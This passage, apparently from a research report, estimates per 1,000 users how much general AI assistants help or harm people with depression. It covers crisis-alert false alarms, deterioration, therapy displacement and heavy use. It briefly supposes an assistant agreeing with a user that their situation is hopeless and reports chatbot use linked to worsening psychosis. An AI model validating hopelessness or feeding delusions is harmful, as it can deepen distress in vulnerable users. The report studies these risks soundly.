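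Companies can reduce this problem by explaining exactly what triggers an alert and who receives it. MindSpot's terms of use warn users that staff will try to phone them if concerned about their safety, and a quarter of users still reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature lets adults decide in advance whether anyone should be told about a crisis, though the people who most need it may be the least likely to set it up.

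False alarms are a bigger problem for general assistants than for mental health services, because a much smaller share of their users are in crisis. In tests, Koko's software caught 64% of crisis posts and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. If the same software checked a million assistant users, of whom 1,500 were planning suicide, it would catch 960 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 other people. Only about one alarm in 22 would be right. OpenAI's software must raise far fewer false alarms, since it flags only 0.15% of weekly users in total.

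A false alarm that only shows someone a helpline number is a minor annoyance, but one that leads to a police visit can be frightening or dangerous. Companies could therefore show a number on weak evidence but have a person review the case before contacting anyone. Some alarms that seem false may also be correct. Of the Koko users who said the app had misclassified them and who answered at follow-up, 41% reported using a crisis service.

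Human review would be expensive at this scale. At MindSpot, about a quarter of the people who reported a suicidal plan or intent needed an urgent referral, and each referral took three hours. If the same share of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week needed one, the referrals would take about 860,000 hours of work a week, or roughly 23,000 full-time staff. The real number could be much lower because some of the 1.2 million are false alarms, but a small review team still couldn't provide MindSpot's level of care.

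The last objection is that cautious assistants may leave people with nobody to talk to. More than half of Koko's reluctant users said they just wanted to chat, and giving them a helpline number and ending the conversation doesn't meet that need.

An assistant can recommend professional help without ending the conversation, as the instructed version of GPT-4 did in the Afghan trial, so protecting users doesn't require turning them away. But a long, comforting conversation could delay a call to someone who can help in person. To test whether it does, researchers could give distressed users a helpline referral, randomly assign the assistant to either stop or continue discussing their distress, and ask both groups the next day whether they had contacted anyone.

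## An estimate of benefits and harms, with numbers

Suppose 1,000 adults with symptoms of depression use a general assistant for support over eight weeks. Roughly 30 to 80 more of them would respond (have their symptoms fall by at least half) than if they had received no help, and roughly 110 to 160 fewer than if they had seen a therapist. No trial has measured these numbers. We calculated them by combining response rates from therapy trials with effect sizes from trials of apps, chatbots and ChatGPT.

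### How many would respond anyway

Some depressed people get much better without treatment. *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2026) pooled 387 trials with 47,315 patients. In the control groups 19% responded, compared with 39% of people in therapy. The control rate stayed between 17% and 21% at all levels of severity, which makes it useful for this estimate because the severity of depression varies so much among assistants' users.

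Response rates vary a little with the type of control group. In their 2024 comparison, Cuijpers and colleagues found rates of 16% on waiting lists and 19% under usual care.

Both analyses count everyone who dropped out as a non-responder. About 16% of controls in the 2026 analysis dropped out, so if they responded as often as those who stayed, the true response rate was closer to 23%. The estimate below uses 20%, or 200 people in 1,000. The therapies averaged nine sessions, so at one session a week the trials lasted about nine weeks, close to the eight assumed here.

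### Extra people who respond

The conversion formula that Furukawa and Leucht tested turns an effect size into a response rate:

| Case | Effect size | Equivalent in PHQ-9 points | Responders per 1,000 | Extra responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | | | 200 | |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.5 | 229 | 29 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 1.4 | 277 | 77 |
| High | 0.40 | 2.2 | 329 | 129 |

The middle case has the most support. The two trials that compared ChatGPT with no treatment averaged 0.28, and so did the pooled trials of phone apps. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* cites an analysis of 18 chatbot trials that found 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34).

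Ordinary use probably helps less than use in a trial, and the low case allows for this. Most people who turn to ChatGPT for support do so far less often than Kuta asked participants to, and some also take medication or have appointments, which leave less for an assistant to add. The trial by Zhu and colleagues implies an effect of only about 0.15, even against a waiting list. An effect of zero is also possible.

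The best evidence for the high case is Kuta's 0.44 and the 0.40 for chatbots that teach CBT. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found a larger average, 0.46, in 11 trials. But its interval runs from −0.10 to 1.02, and the true effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from −0.58 to 1.50. An average this uncertain is a weak reason to expect 129 extra responders. The true figure is probably between the low and middle cases.

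The therapy trials also provide a rough check on the formula. It predicts that their average effect of 0.77 would raise the response rate from 19% to about 46%, but only 39% responded, so it overstated the number of extra responders by about a third. Much of that gap arises because the researchers counted dropouts as failures, but the figures in the table may still be somewhat high.

### People who get worse

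In the trials of unguided courses that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, about 9% of controls deteriorated, or 90 people in 1,000. The effect of an assistant on that number is unknown, so the estimate has three cases:

| Case | Odds ratio | People who get worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As protective as an unguided course | 0.62 | 58 | 32 fewer |
| No effect | 1.0 | 90 | None |
| Harmful | 1.3 | 114 | 24 more |

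The odds ratio of 1.3 is an assumption. No trial has found that assistants increase deterioration by this much, but none has ruled it out. For example, Luettgau and colleagues' trial of advice from GPT-4o could have missed a rise in deterioration from 7% to 9%, which is an odds ratio of 1.3.

The protective case may be too generous. If an assistant prevented deterioration only by improving the average user's symptoms, an effect of 0.25 would mean 34 fewer people getting worse, which is close to the figure in the table. An effect of 0.10 would mean only about 15 fewer. The odds ratio of 0.76 from trials comparing courses with usual care would mean 20 fewer.

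*Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* describes a trial with socially anxious students. Three months later, deterioration was 9.4 percentage points less common with digital self-help than on a waiting list, but the interval ran from 21.2 points less common to 2.4 points more common, so the result is compatible with no effect. The upper end is 24 more people per 1,000 getting worse, the same as in the harmful case.

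An assistant could be harmful in this sense and still produce extra responders. For example, it might help one person plan their week but agree with another that their situation is hopeless.

The balance then depends on the size of the benefit. With a middle-sized benefit, 77 more people would respond and 24 more would get worse, a ratio of about three to one. With a low benefit, 29 more would respond and 24 more would get worse, so nearly as many people would be harmed as helped.

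### Rare severe events

Kuta's three-week trial recorded no adverse events, but by the rule of three, the true rate of severe events could still be as high as about 80 per 1,000 users.

Nobody believes the true figure is near 80 per 1,000. If a third of the patients used AI for emotional purposes, the hospital records that Bergson and colleagues searched suggest that psychosis worsened with chatbot use in about 0.4 of every 1,000 users over more than three years. That estimate is probably too low. The two figures differ by a factor of about 200, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

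A group of 1,000 is too small for estimating an effect on suicide. At the worldwide rate, about 15 in a million people would die by suicide in eight weeks, so a 30% change in risk would mean about five more or five fewer deaths. The numbers would be higher among depressed people, but still far too small for any trial so far to detect a change.

### What users would otherwise have done

The next table compares the assistant with better alternatives than the no-help baseline used so far. The assumed effect is 0.27 for an unguided course and 0.42 for a guided one, and the therapist's 39% comes directly from the 2026 analysis.

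| Alternative | Responders per 1,000 with the alternative | Difference with an assistant: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 200 | +29 | +77 | +129 |
| Unguided course | 284 | −55 | −7 | +45 |
| Guided course | 337 | −108 | −60 | −8 |
| Therapist | 390 | −161 | −113 | −61 |

In the middle case, an assistant does about as well as an unguided course. It could do better in practice, because the courses in REEACT added no clear benefit to usual care. It could also do worse than a chatbot built for therapy, as in Zhu and colleagues' trial, though Kuta found no clear difference.

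The row for an unguided course applies only to depression. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* pooled 168 trials and found digital interventions clearly better than usual care only for depression and insomnia. Someone with panic disorder may therefore lose less than someone with depression by choosing an assistant over a course.

The therapist's advantage may be smaller than it looks. The effect of therapy was 0.58 in the trials with a low risk of bias, and between 0.38 and 0.65 after corrections for unpublished trials. At 0.38, about 322 people in 1,000 would respond to therapy, only 45 more than in the middle case for an assistant. In the trial of Kai, group therapy had no clear advantage over the chatbot for depression. But chatbot trials have similar weaknesses, so correcting only the therapy figure would make the comparison unfair.

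People who emphasise access argue that the first row describes most users, and that for them a modest benefit is better than none. Kuta cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Waiting times for mental health services average more than three months, so even people who have asked for therapy would often not get any within eight weeks.

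The opposing worry is that assistants displace better care. Someone who gets some relief from ChatGPT each evening may cancel a therapy appointment or never make one. The best evidence on both arguments comes from Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), who surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49. Of these, 638 used AI tools for mental health support at least once in a typical week, and 511 of the 638 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked the 511 whether they had seen professionals more or less often since they began using AI:

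| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Currently seeing one | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |

More current patients had increased their visits than reduced them, so AI may lead some people towards therapy or help them make use of it. But anyone who gave up therapy entirely because of AI would be in the third row, where four times as many people reported fewer visits as reported more.

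Neither row measures displacement, because people who had finished therapy, recovered or lost their insurance would also report fewer visits. Ueda and colleagues caution that the answers show perceived changes and can't establish the cause. The participants came from an online panel, which may include unusually heavy users of technology.

The survey also complicates the access argument, because four in five of the AI users had seen a professional before. Someone who has seen a therapist in the past may still be unable to afford one now, though. Black respondents had about twice the odds of white respondents of using AI for support, which Ueda and colleagues suggest may reflect cost, stigma and mistrust of services.

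Compared with no help, therapy produces 190 extra responders per 1,000 people, and an assistant produces 77 in the middle case. The gains and losses therefore cancel out if 41% of the assistant's users (77 divided by 190) give up therapy to use it. This break-even share is 15% in the low case and 68% in the high case.

In the survey, 145 of the 638 AI users (23%) saw professionals less often. If all of them had lost a full course of effective therapy because of AI, there would still be about 34 more responders per 1,000 users in the middle case, but about 14 fewer in the low case. The share who did is probably well below 23%, since some would have stopped anyway and others only cut back. Lost therapy therefore seems unlikely to cancel a middle-sized benefit, but it could cancel a small one.

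The alternative to an assistant could also be a friend. About 60% of respondents said they usually turned to family when they had mental health concerns, and nearly as many named friends, while 19% put AI among their top three sources of support. No trial has compared talking to an assistant about depression with talking to a friend about it. Texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, but that result can't be converted into a response rate.

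### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the middle case, the table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Range | Change in responders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Response without treatment | 16% to 23% | 68 to 82 more |
| Effect of the assistant | 0.10 to 0.40 | 29 to 129 more |
| What users would otherwise have done | No help to seeing a therapist | 77 more to 113 fewer |

The third row, the alternative to using an assistant, matters most, and researchers know least about it. A larger trial of ChatGPT against a waiting list would narrow the range in the second row but not the third. Researchers could narrow the third by randomly giving some people who are about to look for help free access to an assistant, then counting how many in each group start therapy over the next year.

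### Severe depression

The benefit lost by giving up therapy rises steeply with severity. In the 2026 analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues, 32% of people responded to therapy in trials whose participants had mild symptoms on average, compared with 20% of controls. In trials whose participants had much more severe depression, the rates were 44% and 17%. If an assistant's effect is 0.25 at both levels, choosing it over therapy would mean about 43 fewer responders per 1,000 people with mild symptoms and about 200 fewer per 1,000 with severe ones. The break-even share falls from 64% for mild symptoms to 26% for severe ones.

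The contrast is less certain than it looks from those numbers. The analysis compared the average severity of whole trials, not of individual patients, and the link between severity and benefit disappeared in the trials with a low risk of bias. The assumption that an assistant works equally well in severe depression comes from the results for unguided courses, and nobody has tested it for assistants.

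### Suicidal thoughts

For people with frequent suicidal thoughts, the trial of online DBT skills provides a baseline rate of self-harm but not an estimate of an assistant's effect. In the usual-care group, about three people per 1,000 harmed themselves every eight weeks, assuming the risk was steady. An assistant is too different from the skills training to assume that it would raise that rate in the same way, and it could even lower the rate, so no estimate of its effect on this group is defensible.

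### Adolescents

Deterioration seems to be more common among young people. In trials of therapy for depression in children and adolescents, 13% of controls and 6% of those in therapy got worse, according to *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*. With a starting rate of 13%, the three cases become 45 fewer people getting worse, no change, and 33 more people getting worse.

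A critique, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, re-estimated the rates from the same trials. It tried to remove measurement error and counted any real worsening, however small, which gave rates of 36% for controls and 19% for those in therapy. With the same assumed odds ratio, the harmful case would then mean 62 more young people getting worse, almost twice as many as with the original rates. Therapy roughly halves the rate under either definition, so the choice of definition mainly changes how common deterioration appears to be.

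The larger gap is that nobody knows what odds ratio to use. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* found only three depression trials that reported deterioration, each with a handful of cases. In one of them, nobody who responded at the end had got worse. When the reviewers counted missing participants as worse, there were four cases with the programme and none without it. Three trials with so few cases can't support an estimate even for structured programmes, let alone for ChatGPT.

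### Heavy daily use

The middle case should not be scaled up for people who use an assistant every day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, and no better off than people who had talked to the model only once. Converted in the same way as the other effects, the difference between topics is zero to 16 fewer responders per 1,000 among people who discussed emotional topics. The participants were ordinary adults, so depressed people could gain more, but the result gives no reason to expect more benefit from more conversation. Over the month, participants also rated emotional conversations as less and less helpful relative to political ones.

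Surveys suggest that why people use chatbots matters as well as how much they use them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more intensively generally reported higher well-being, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. Unhappy people may look for more companionship, so we can't estimate an effect size from this result.

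Displacement is also a bigger concern for heavy users. Ueda and colleagues counted 99 heavy users, mostly people who used AI for support daily or for long periods on several days a week. Of these, 42 saw professionals less often than before. That share is close to the 41% at which lost therapy would cancel the benefit in the middle case, assuming AI caused every reduction and the therapy would have worked. People with suicidal thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users (1.5 to 3.9), so the estimate is least reliable for a group that includes many of the people at greatest risk.
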